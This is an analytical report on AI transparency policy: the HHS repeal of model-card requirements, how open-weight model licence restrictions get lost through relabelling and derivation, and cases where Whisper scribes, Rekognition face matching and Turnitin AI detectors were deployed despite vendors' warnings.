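By the time of the final rule, the agency had apparently concluded that clinicians seldom used the cards. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that favours the repeal, reports the agency's conclusion that clinicians in high-pressure work made little use of them. Nonalgorithmic's summary of the agency's reasoning is that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. Neither account mentions a measurement. Gayed also writes that vendors had been paying engineers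 "to build a screen nobody read", which goes further than the agency's evidence.

Doctors' representatives disagreed with the repeal, though they, like its supporters, were reporting impressions. In a comment quoted by Healthcare Dive, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argued that dropping the requirements would weaken trust in clinical AI just as its use was accelerating. WEDI, a health technology industry group, told the agency that physicians had found the decision-support requirement valuable. Its comment was about the whole requirement, of which the source attributes were only one part, so it does not establish that the physicians had read them.

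### Purchasing committees as the real readers

Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside but argues that clinicians were never the main audience. Some of the public comments agreed, saying the main readers are the hospital teams responsible for AI governance, purchasing and safety. Such a team could ask for the list as evidence before a tool goes live, then later compare the vendor's promises with the tool's performance.

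The complaint that clinicians are too busy to read the statements matters less if purchasing committees read them, because a committee has more time than a nurse and can refuse to buy the tool. One careful reader on the committee could affect every patient in the hospital, so the statements could have a large effect even if they get very few clicks. But thousands of clicks from doctors might have changed nothing, because the doctors had no say over which tool the hospital used.

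The agency also objected that it had looked and found no public evidence that administrators used the information or that hospitals chose better tools as a result. Defenders of the rule therefore need examples of committees that read the list and then rejected a tool, limited it to certain patients or tested it before using it. Nonalgorithmic explains what a committee could do with the list but does not report any such decision.

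*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to AI governance for hospitals, provides some support. The guide's intake checklist for clinical AI tools requires the source attributes. According to the guide, a vendor who cannot or will not supply them is breaking the certification requirements, and some of the risk then passes to the hospital. The guide also applies the requirement to tools that a hospital develops itself and runs within certified software, and reports that this led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards as their format.

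If that is accurate, the rule changed how some large hospitals document their own models, but it is less clear whether it changed which models they use. A committee using the checklist might study the intended use of a sepsis alert, notice that the developer tested it only on adults, and keep it out of the children's ward. Or it might only confirm that the vendor has filled in all 31 fields, which doesn't require much reading. That check would still exclude vendors who refuse to document their products, but a tool whose answers are complete but worrying would pass.

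Survey figures on how many hospitals have such committees would not answer the question either, because a committee may never ask for the list, or may ask for it and buy the tool regardless. The most useful data would be the committees' own records of the tools they considered, the facts they consulted and what they decided. Vendors' access logs would help show whether anyone opened the list, particularly in the weeks before a purchase.

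A committee also needs more than a vendor's description to know how a tool behaves after purchase. Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repealed list with a pilot in which AI helps Medicare, the public insurer, decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the share rose to 84% after human clinical review, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The gap became public because the government kept records of the reviews and a public-records lawsuit forced their release. Even a vendor's accurate account of its own tests might not have predicted the gap.

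Hospitals can still ask for the same information without the rule. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 facts in purchase contracts and again with every model update. This could be an improvement in one respect, since a hospital that has negotiated for a document is more likely to read it than one that receives it automatically. A contract can also cover vendors outside the certification programme.

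But not every hospital can insist on such terms. Gayed reports that the health department had also planned to drop all 13 of the programme's privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they had the least power to get those features written into a contract. They have no more bargaining power when they ask how a sepsis alert was tested. Yet the department removed the model cards, even though a large majority of commenters on that proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Gayed defends treating the two differently, arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security themselves, whereas the market can decide how vendors should explain their AI. But a small hospital without the data or staff to test a predictive tool may find its accuracy just as hard to verify.

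## Do use restrictions survive when a model is copied, retrained and built into software?

A hospital can ask for a model's documentation in its contract with a vendor. But the developer of an open-weight model often has no contract with the companies that use it, because they can get a copy from somebody else. A restriction on use reaches them only if it stays with the model as people copy it, retrain it and build it into software.

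Many developers rely on licences to keep use restrictions in force when a model is copied, retrained or built into software. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 170,000 model repositories on Hugging Face. By January 2024, 41,700 had a Responsible AI License (RAIL) and 3,566 had Meta's Llama 2 licence. Both licences restrict use, and together they covered about a quarter of the repositories. For example, the RAIL licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids using the model to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

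### Where a restriction can drop out

Google's licence for its open-weight Gemma models forbids uses such as generating pornography. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative must also give the recipient a copy of the agreement, according to Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. In a hypothetical case, the restriction could disappear like this:

1. **The original model.** Google publishes Gemma with the licence, and a hobbyist downloads it.
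2. **The derivative.** The hobbyist retrains the model on insurance documents, uploads the result to Hugging Face and labels it Apache 2.0, which allows any use.
3. **The host.** Hugging Face displays the label that the hobbyist chose. Its policy also asks for a file with the licence text, but the site does not enforce this, as Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, point out.
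4. **The application.** A software company finds the hobbyist's model, sees a familiar licence and builds the model into an insurer's chatbot.

The hobbyist had no right to offer the model on those terms. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a 2026 count by an industry analyst firm, makes the same point about models that developers trained using Llama and labelled Apache. But the software company can't detect the problem from the label, which the insurer probably never sees.

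### Licences and cards down the family tree

Laufer and colleagues measured how often licences change when one model is derived from another. They collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and linked each derivative to the model it came from. The licence differed in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000. The rate was probably higher for derivatives of models with use restrictions, because permissive licences were the most common and developers have little reason to change the licence when they build on an Apache-licensed model.

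Changes between common licences mostly went in one direction. For each pair, the researchers checked which licence more often replaced the other, then ranked the licences from those that tended to be replaced to those that tended to replace them. The best ranking matched the more common direction for 132 of 140 pairs and 84% of the individual changes. Gemma's licence came first, followed by two Llama licences and two from the RAIL family, while MIT was ninth and Apache 2.0 thirteenth. When models derived directly from Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

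Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement, but carelessness could produce the same pattern. A programmer who puts an Apache licence on every upload will relabel a Gemma model without thinking about Google's terms. A changed label doesn't prove a violation either, since the parent model's developer may have given permission.

A parent model's card was also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". The missing text can easily include the parent's limitation statement. Copying the whole card would not entirely solve this, because retraining can remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones. A short card with a link to the parent might be enough for a careful reader, but Jewitt and colleagues found that only 29.6% of 1.9 million models named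 a base model, though some of the others had no parent to name.

RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 70% had no licence. Among the rest, RAIL licences were the third most common family, after Apache and MIT. A derivative without a licence is still subject to its parent's terms, but a programmer who downloads it has no licence text to read. The problem is smaller for companies than the 70% figure suggests, because they mostly choose popular models, and Chae and colleagues found that those usually have a licence.

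Long chains of derived models also matter less than their length suggests. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of model downloads go to models two or more derivations away from the original. Most downloads are therefore at most one step from the original licence, so use restrictions are lost mainly at the first relabelling.

### An audit of models inside software

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether restrictions survive when models are built into software. The researchers collected licence data on 1.6 million models and traced the popular ones into almost 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, they concluded that the project had dropped restrictive terms or otherwise conflicted with the model's licence.

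To link models to software projects, the researchers took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for each model's full name, such as "microsoft/codebert-base". They searched only files in Python, the main programming language for AI. A name can also appear in a comment or in disabled code, so they analysed each file's structure and kept only files with code that loaded the model. This left 6,999 models in 136,375 projects. They then ran a licence scanner on each project's licence and notice files and compared the results with the model's licence.

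The audit flagged 128,568 of 362,424 links. In 84.9% of the flagged links, the model had a licence written for AI, which often includes use restrictions, and the project had a permissive one. A typical case would be a program that loads a Llama model and comes with only an MIT licence. 0.4% of all links from models with AI licences led to a project with the same kind of licence.

These figures show that the software's own licences rarely include the restrictions. The researchers did not examine what the programs did, so the figures don't show whether anyone used a model for a prohibited purpose. A harmless homework helper would count as a conflict if it had the wrong licence file, and a program that harasses people would be missed if its licence complied.

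The 35.5% figure may be too high even as a measure of paperwork. Code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name normally downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs. The project's author may therefore have shared only the code that fetches the model, and users can still find the original licence on the model's page. In that case, whether the author had to include the licence terms depends on how the licence defines distribution.

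The result also depends heavily on how researchers judge compatibility. Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of rules to the same stage, one from an earlier study and one from an EU tool for conventional software licences, and got conflict rates of only 1.1% and 3.2%. Neither set accounted properly for AI licences. Without the links from AI licences to permissive ones, the 2025 audit's own rate would fall from 35.5% to about 5%. The audit's rate therefore mostly reflects conflicts involving AI licences, which makes it more relevant to use restrictions but also more dependent on how the researchers interpreted those licences.

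In other respects the audit misses a lot. It covers only public code, which excludes the private code behind most commercial products, including the insurer's chatbot. It also leaves out less popular models, programs in other languages and programs that load a model from a renamed local copy. Finally, it relies on the licence label each model's uploader chose. If a hobbyist has relabelled a Gemma derivative as Apache 2.0, a permissively licensed program that uses it will pass the audit, even though the relabelling dropped the restriction.

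#### The automated checker

The researchers also built LicenseRec, a prototype that checks for licence conflicts and suggests a fix. It breaks each licence into permissions, duties and prohibitions. Two licences conflict if one requires something the other forbids, such as sharing source code. The researchers added rules for AI licences by hand, including the common requirement to keep the original terms with any application. When a project uses several models, LicenseRec recommends licences that are compatible with all of them.

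LicenseRec found at least one suitable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects, so most of the licensing could be corrected without replacing the model. This result shows only that a suitable licence exists, since the researchers did not report asking any programmers to adopt one. Some conflicts have no such solution, for example when a company builds a commercial product on a model whose licence forbids commercial use. LicenseRec also relies on labels, as the audit did, so it can't detect a restriction that somebody has already removed.

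A better licence file would make the restrictions visible to the next programmer, but it would not change what an existing application does. Its value depends on whether that programmer reads the file and follows the restrictions.

#### Permissive licences get lost too

The same research group's 2026 audit helps explain why terms disappear. It covered three permissive licences, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD, whose main condition is that people keep the licence text and copyright notice. Although this takes almost no effort and does not interfere with any product, 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences lacked the full licence text.

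The researchers then looked only at models that included both the licence text and a copyright notice. They found 2,104 links from these models to software projects, and the projects had preserved the notice in 121 of them (5.75%). Some of the rest may not have needed to, again because a program that downloads a model does not necessarily redistribute it. But the rate is so low that resistance to use restrictions can't be the main reason licence terms disappear. Many programmers apparently treat the licence as a label on a web page and never look for terms to pass on.

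The researchers partly blame the design of the hosting sites. On GitHub, programmers usually put a licence file at the top level of a project, and 91.9% of the applications in the audit contained a full licence text. On Hugging Face, the licence is usually an entry in the model card. Developers on the two sites may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a host could preserve more licences by making a licence file a normal part of every upload.

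### Whether a developer could enforce the terms

If Google objected to how the insurer's chatbot used its model, it would first need a legal claim against a software company it had never dealt with. Copyright would be the most useful basis. If copyright covers a model's parameters, or weights, anyone who copies them needs permission, and the hobbyist could not give permission that Google had withheld. The software company could then be liable even though it had never seen Google's licence.

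Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright probably does not cover a model's weights. US copyright law requires a human author, but an automated training process produces the weights. The weights are also functional, because they are numbers that determine how a computer turns an input into an output, and copyright does not protect purely functional things.

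A developer could argue instead that the weights contain protected material from the training data. But most developers do not own that material, and in lawsuits over training they tend to insist that their models rarely or never store copies of it. A developer that defended its licence this way would undermine its own position in those lawsuits.

Even if copyright protects a model, it might not be enough to enforce a use restriction. US courts distinguish conditions on the permission to copy a work from promises about what the user will do, and breaking a promise supports only a claim for breach of contract. A ban on using a model to give medical advice has little to do with copying it, so a court might well treat the ban as a promise.

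Contract law has a different weakness, because a contract binds only the people who made it. The hobbyist may have accepted Google's terms by downloading Gemma, but the software company accepted only the hobbyist's. Even the claim against the hobbyist is uncertain, because some US courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows, as Henderson and Lemley explain. Developers that serve a model from their own computers are better off, since every customer deals with them directly and they can close an account without going to court.

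The two lawyers knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms by late 2024. They doubt that cost is the main obstacle, because some of these developers are among the world's largest companies. Meta tried a cheaper method in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model. It gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

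Courts might still enforce use restrictions on models, as they have enforced open-source licences for ordinary software. The 2026 audit cites a US ruling that treated the terms of such licences as enforceable copyright conditions, and a 2024 French appeal court ruling that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange. But those cases involved code, which copyright clearly protects. Until a court rules on weights, neither developers nor users can be sure whether the restrictions are enforceable.

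Henderson and Lemley only partly regret this. Like Klyman, they worry that use restrictions could deter safety researchers, and they object that some of the same licences forbid people to build competing models. They would prefer statutes that ban harmful uses, which would apply to everyone, wherever they got the model. They acknowledge that until such statutes pass, developers would have even fewer ways to prevent misuse.

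### Do companies comply anyway?

A licence can influence a company even if the company would probably win a lawsuit over it. McDuff and colleagues argue that use restrictions deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because corporate legal teams make sure their companies comply with the agreements they adopt. Legal uncertainty may strengthen this effect, since cautious lawyers will often advise against risking a lawsuit whose outcome they cannot predict. Klyman made a similar prediction.

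McDuff and colleagues, like Klyman, did not measure compliance. They interviewed four people who had chosen such licences for their own projects, rather than companies that had to obey them. Several of the researchers also belong to the organisation behind the RAIL licences. The GitHub audit does not refute them, because it covers public code rather than the products that corporate lawyers are most likely to review.

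Some evidence suggests that having a legal department does not ensure careful licensing. The 2026 audit covered 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Microsoft and Intel. Only seven, or 1.5%, included both the licence text and a copyright notice. But these omissions were mostly in the organisations' own releases, and a company may take more care when somebody else could sue it.

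#### Image models of real people

The deterrent is weakest for individuals who are hard to identify. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two model-sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, for derivative models made to produce images of particular people. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models they analyzed more closely, 96% depicted women, with no indication that the women had consented.

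Not all of these models were for sexual images, but the descriptions and tags of many indicated that purpose. The researchers judged the models from this information and did not generate any images, so they could not measure what users made. The models they examined were built on two popular open-weight families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. According to Henderson and Lemley, the licences of open image models almost universally contain terms that would prohibit sexual images of people without their consent. Both hosting sites' terms also prohibited such images.

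Copying licences more reliably would probably have achieved little here, because anyone who advertises a model for sexual images of a real person is unlikely to stop when a file repeats a ban that the host already imposes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts and regulators, as well as developers, could do more. A host can at least remove a model, whatever the courts decide about weights, and payment companies have since pressed model-sharing sites to act. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images.

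#### Rakuten and Cursor

Large companies have more to lose from exposure. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 under Apache 2.0 and promoted it as Japan's largest domestically developed high-performance model. Observers soon found that it was based on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. DeepSeek had moved V3 to the MIT licence a year earlier (SiliconANGLE, *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license*, 2025), so Rakuten could use and modify it but had to keep the licence notice. Rakuten removed DeepSeek's licence file and then added a notice (King of Computer Media, *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model*, 2026).

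A less clear case, involving the American coding tool Cursor, came to light in the same month. The company launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a programmer intercepted the tool's network traffic and found Kimi's name in a model identifier. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, so the discovery was partly luck.

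Moonshot releases Kimi models under a modified MIT licence. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the added clause from an earlier version, Kimi K2. The clause requires a company to prominently display the model's name in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor, which VentureBeat valued at $29.3 billion, presumably exceeded the revenue threshold. VentureBeat concluded that the company may not have been meeting the attribution requirement.

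Cursor disputed this. An executive quoted by Dataconomy said the company was following the licence, and Moonshot confirmed that Cursor used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a model host. That arrangement may have replaced the public terms, so nobody has established that Cursor broke the licence. A Cursor co-founder admitted that not mentioning Kimi was "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

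Rakuten and Cursor both responded quickly to public embarrassment, without a court ruling. This fits the argument that firms care about licences, although both acted only after somebody had noticed. The terms were also easy to obey, since Rakuten had to restore a notice and Cursor had to mention a name. Neither case shows how a company would respond to a use restriction that required it to give up a product.

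Moonshot has since tightened its terms for hosts. Under the licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Willison notes that Moonshot no longer calls this a modified MIT licence. A host that signs has a direct contract with Moonshot, which could enforce the terms even if copyright does not cover the weights. The clause does not apply to smaller hosts, or to a company that downloads the model and runs it only for its own products.

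## Which deployments went ahead despite a published warning?

A limitation statement is only advice, unlike a licence restriction. Journalists and researchers have documented hospitals, police forces and universities deploying AI models against such advice, and in several cases the organisation knew about the warning.

### Whisper in hospitals

Whisper is OpenAI's open-weight speech-recognition model. In the model card for the smallest version, *whisper-tiny*, OpenAI recommends against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccuracies can have serious consequences. The company urges users to test the model in their own setting first, and acknowledges that Whisper may produce text that nobody spoke. This is more useful than most limitation statements because it describes a particular fault and where it matters. But it appears under the heading "Evaluated Use",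 far below the code for running the model, so a programmer could copy the code without seeing the warning.

*OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, October 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using an AI scribe based on Whisper. The scribe, built by the company Nabla, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits.

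#### What Nabla did about the warning

Nabla knew about the problem. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, the company's reply to the criticism, Raison and Humeau write that Whisper's limitations were "exactly why" it had spent three years and $5 million training its own version, using 7,000 hours of recorded medical encounters. Nabla's software also splits each draft note into separate facts, which a language model checks against the transcript and what is known about the patient. The product then reminds clinicians to review the note.

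If that account is accurate, Nabla added safeguards because of the model's limitations, even though this is the best-known example of an ignored warning. It isn't clear how much the model card influenced that decision. Nabla could have discovered in its own tests that the model invented text, and it also had reason to retrain the model to handle medical terms better.

The automatic check also compares the note only with the transcript, so it would miss a drug that Whisper's successor invented in the transcript. The clinician's memory may then be the only safeguard, because Nabla normally erased the recording. Raison and Humeau explain that clinicians could keep the audio of a visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented, but that storing everything by default would create worse privacy problems.

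It is less clear what the hospitals knew. The warning's strength also depended on where a company got the model. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* said OpenAI's usage policies prohibited certain high-stakes uses of Whisper through its paid service. The model card for the downloadable version only recommends against them. The advice is weaker still in *openai-whisper-large*, an entry in Microsoft's catalogue of cloud models, which states that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains".

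Nabla could also argue that it had followed the advice, since its tool writes notes and leaves the decisions to doctors. OpenAI did not define what counts as a decision-making context. But a doctor may rely on last year's notes when prescribing a drug, so an error in them can affect that decision.

#### How often Whisper invents text

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) made the main measurement in *Careless Whisper*. In April and May 2023, they ran 13,140 short interview clips through Whisper twice. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they looked for passages that differed between the runs and made the transcript longer than a human's. They then checked those passages by hand.

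Whisper invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4%. The researchers judged the invented text harmful in 38% of those transcripts, for example because it added violence or a false health condition. The rate of invention was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, probably because people with aphasia pause more and Whisper tends to fill silences. The true rates may be higher, since the method misses invented text that was identical in both runs.

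Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable invented text on any of the 187 clips. This comparison favors those services, because the researchers had selected the clips for Whisper's failures, and another system might fail on different ones. The same problem affects a test by Nabla (2024), which ran its own model on the 187 clips and found no invented text. Whisper had improved by December 2023, when it failed on only 12 of them.

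These studies measured errors rather than injuries. Burke and Schellmann identified no patient harmed by an invented passage, and they note that medical confidentiality makes such cases hard to find. Bjarnason, who writes about web development, calls their report a "mixed bag" because it combines anecdotes with studies that used different versions of Whisper and different kinds of audio. Schellmann is also an author of the main study, so the report and the study are not fully independent.

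#### AI scribes in 2026

The publicity does not seem to have slowed Nabla's growth. Nabla now advertises more than 85,000 clinicians, 130 health organisations and 20 million encounters a year. Whisper's fault also persists in the basic model. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large version of Whisper invented text for 86.88% of audio clips that contained no speech. Adjusting the model's internal activity reduced this to 27.33%. These figures describe an extreme case, since consultations are mostly speech.

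AI scribes in general often make errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products. They don't identify the products' underlying models. In a strict review, AI models confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. Two clinicians checked a sample of 33 of these errors and upheld 32. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations.

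Between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained an error, depending on the reviewing standard. Doctors' own notes have errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. A hospital that deploys a tool despite a warning may therefore be making a reasonable choice, particularly if its doctors are short of time, but it needs to compare the tool's notes with its existing ones to find out.

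Ontario's government tested scribes before approving them and still approved products that made serious mistakes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave vendors two simulated consultations and had medical professionals evaluate the notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the results for the 20 vendors that won approval:

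- Nine systems invented information, such as a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for having a presence in Ontario. The pass mark was 371, so a vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still passed. Doctors received guidelines on checking the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

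This case weakens the argument that statements will work if they reach purchasing teams. The evaluators had more specific information than a model card normally provides, but the scoring rules made it almost irrelevant. Supply Ontario has since agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases and to explore mandatory confirmation by doctors, but it rejected the auditor's recommendation to give criteria such as accuracy more weight.

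The auditor cited England as a better example because, under national guidance from April 2025, health organisations there were to use only scribes registered as medical devices. Yet *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use and that none was regulated as a medical device. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless organisations ignored the guidance or registration involves little scrutiny.

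### Amazon's advice on face matching

Rekognition is an Amazon service that can compare a photograph with a database of faces. It gives each possible match a confidence score and hides matches below a threshold that customers can set. A higher threshold removes more wrong matches but also more correct ones, especially when the photograph is poor.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied in a blog post, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), that the default threshold of 80% was wrong for public safety and that it recommended 99% where accuracy was important. But an Amazon spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in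 facial recognition systems* (2018) recommended "at least 95% or higher" for law enforcement, so police had two different recommended thresholds.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon was already using Rekognition to search its mugshots. When Gizmodo asked whether it followed Amazon's advice to use a 99% confidence threshold, a spokesperson replied, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Business Insider reports that deputies saw five possible matches for every search, however weak, and no confidence scores. Without the scores, deputies could not have applied the 99% threshold themselves.

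Amazon shares responsibility for this. According to *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, the company had worked with the office to develop a system that returned matches regardless of confidence. Although the Oregon deputies had no confidence scores, Amazon told The Washington Post that police could search with artists' sketches but that it expected them to "pay close attention" to the confidence of any matches.

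More than 150 officers made over 1,000 searches in one year, and the system contributed to dozens of arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. These figures do not show how often the system pointed to the wrong person. Showing officers five candidates without scores may encourage them to treat each one as a possibility, and a 99% threshold might hide the right suspect when the camera image is blurry. This defence of the office's design only works if officers investigate the candidates properly. Amazon had also advised police to use a match as one element of an investigation and never as the sole determinant.

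### When leads became arrests

Police usually describe a face match as an investigative lead, which means it justifies looking into someone but not arresting them. This limit has more force than a vendor's advice because officers legally need probable cause and corroborating evidence, as Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* points out. Yet *Arrested by AI* (Online Journalism Awards), the Post's account of its own investigation, describes police treating matches as evidence of guilt with little or no further work.

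One of the people arrested was Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the crime scene. A transit police detective had run a poor-quality image through face-recognition software, according to the Post's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*. Gatlin could not pay the $75,000 bond, so he went to jail, and he needed more than two years to clear his name.

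Officers may sometimes believe that they have corroborated a match when they have not. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* explains how this happens:

1. The software searches a database for the face that looks most like the suspect's.
2. Police put that person's photograph in a line-up with other people who look less like the suspect.
3. A witness picks the person the software chose, because that person really does look most similar.

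The witness's identification depends on the same resemblance as the software's match, so it isn't independent evidence. Such line-ups led to at least seven of the wrongful arrests. In other cases, an officer compared the two photographs and agreed with the software. A warning that a match is "only a lead" does not prevent either mistake, because it doesn't specify what counts as independent evidence.

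DNA or fingerprints could corroborate a facial recognition match, but police did not always follow them. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* describes the case of a man named Parks, who later sued the police. The DNA and fingerprints matched someone else, and the Post found no sign that police ever charged that person.

The officer may also see the warning when the judge who approves the arrest does not. The Daily Record (2026) quotes Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, as saying that officers who seek a warrant without mentioning face recognition are "hiding or burying the unreliable step". A judge who knew about the match could at least ask what other evidence there was.

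Some police secrecy about facial recognition is deliberate. *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, beSpacific's extract from a Post article by MacMillan and Schaffer, describes records of more than 1,000 investigations from police departments in 15 states. Authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used the software. One Florida department added "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every search result. It said it would disclose the source if somebody asked during a criminal case, but a defendant who doesn't know about the search is unlikely to ask.

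### Detectors of AI writing

Turnitin sells software that universities use to check essays for plagiarism. In April 2023 it added a tool that estimates how much of an essay AI wrote. By July almost 98% of its client institutions had enabled the tool, and it had checked more than 65 million papers, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). The tool flagged 3.3% of them as at least 80% AI-written.

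Turnitin's documentation warns that its AI writing detector may misidentify human writing and "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Some lecturers could easily have seen this warning. Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty* repeats it almost word for word, and the University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* quotes a Turnitin scientist who tells instructors that they make the final interpretation.

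Turnitin promoted its AI writing detector more confidently, writing in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". It said the tool would wrongly flag less than 1% of human-written essays.

A lecturer could easily misread that rate as a 99% chance that a flagged student cheated. Suppose 900 students wrote their own essays and 100 used AI. If the tool wrongly flags 1% of the honest students and catches 80% of the others, it flags nine innocent students and 80 guilty ones. About 10% of the flagged students are innocent (9 ÷ 89), ten times the 1% that the lecturer would expect. That percentage would be higher in a class where fewer students cheated.

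The errors may also fall more heavily on people still learning English. According to a workshop paper from the University of Southern Mississippi, detectors look for regular grammar and limited vocabulary, which are also common in these learners' writing. Researchers who studied several widely used detectors found that the tools wrongly flagged a disproportionate share of essays by non-native speakers.

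Universities have punished students after AI detectors flagged their work, but it is often hard to tell how much the detector's score influenced the decision. Library Learning Space describes a complaint to the OIA, which reviews student complaints against universities. A postgraduate failed a module after Turnitin indicated AI-generated content in an essay that also contained seemingly invented references. The student said they had recorded the references incorrectly. The university agreed to reconsider after the OIA expressed concern that it had not explained its decision in detail.

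The score was not the sole basis because there were also suspicious references, so the university may have complied with Turnitin's wording. Like OpenAI's reference to decision-making contexts, "sole basis" is a loose restriction, because one weak additional reason satisfies it. Under the OIA's stricter guidance, the university bears the burden of proof and decision-makers should understand the software's limits.

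Turnitin has since changed the product as well as the documentation. According to Mount Royal University, the software has not shown a numerical score for results between zero and 20% since July 2024. This prevents lecturers from punishing a student over a specific low score, even if they ignore the warning that such scores are unreliable.

### Who knew, and who paid for the mistakes

| Case | Who bears the cost of an error | Whom the warning reached | What the vendor also said or did |
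|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper in hospitals | Patients | Nabla; perhaps not hospitals or doctors | OpenAI promoted near-human accuracy |
| Rekognition in Oregon | People with mugshots on file | The sheriff's office, but its software hid the scores from deputies | Amazon helped develop a system with no threshold |
| Arrests from face matches | Suspects | Often police, but not always judges or defendants | No consistent pattern across vendors |
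| AI-writing detectors | Students | Lecturers at some universities | Turnitin advertised a false positive rate below 1% |

In all four cases, the people who chose the tool saved time, but its errors could harm people who had not chosen it. Heeding a warning meant giving up a benefit for someone else's sake, which makes even a clear warning easy to discount. The vendors' other messages also gave customers reasons to discount it, and could do so even if they were true. Koenecke and colleagues found that many of Whisper's transcripts were highly accurate, and a hospital could reasonably have taken that as a reason to buy.

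Nabla, the sheriff's office and many universities went ahead knowing the limits, so a more prominent warning would probably have changed little for them. It might have helped doctors and judges, who had the authority to reject a particular note or warrant but often lacked the information to do so.

### Looking for restraint

Abandoned plans rarely become public, so these cases overrepresent failures. Some became public because journalists investigated, defendants sued or outsiders tested a product, as consumer groups have done with AI toys. Regulators have uncovered others, such as the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face matching on shoppers.

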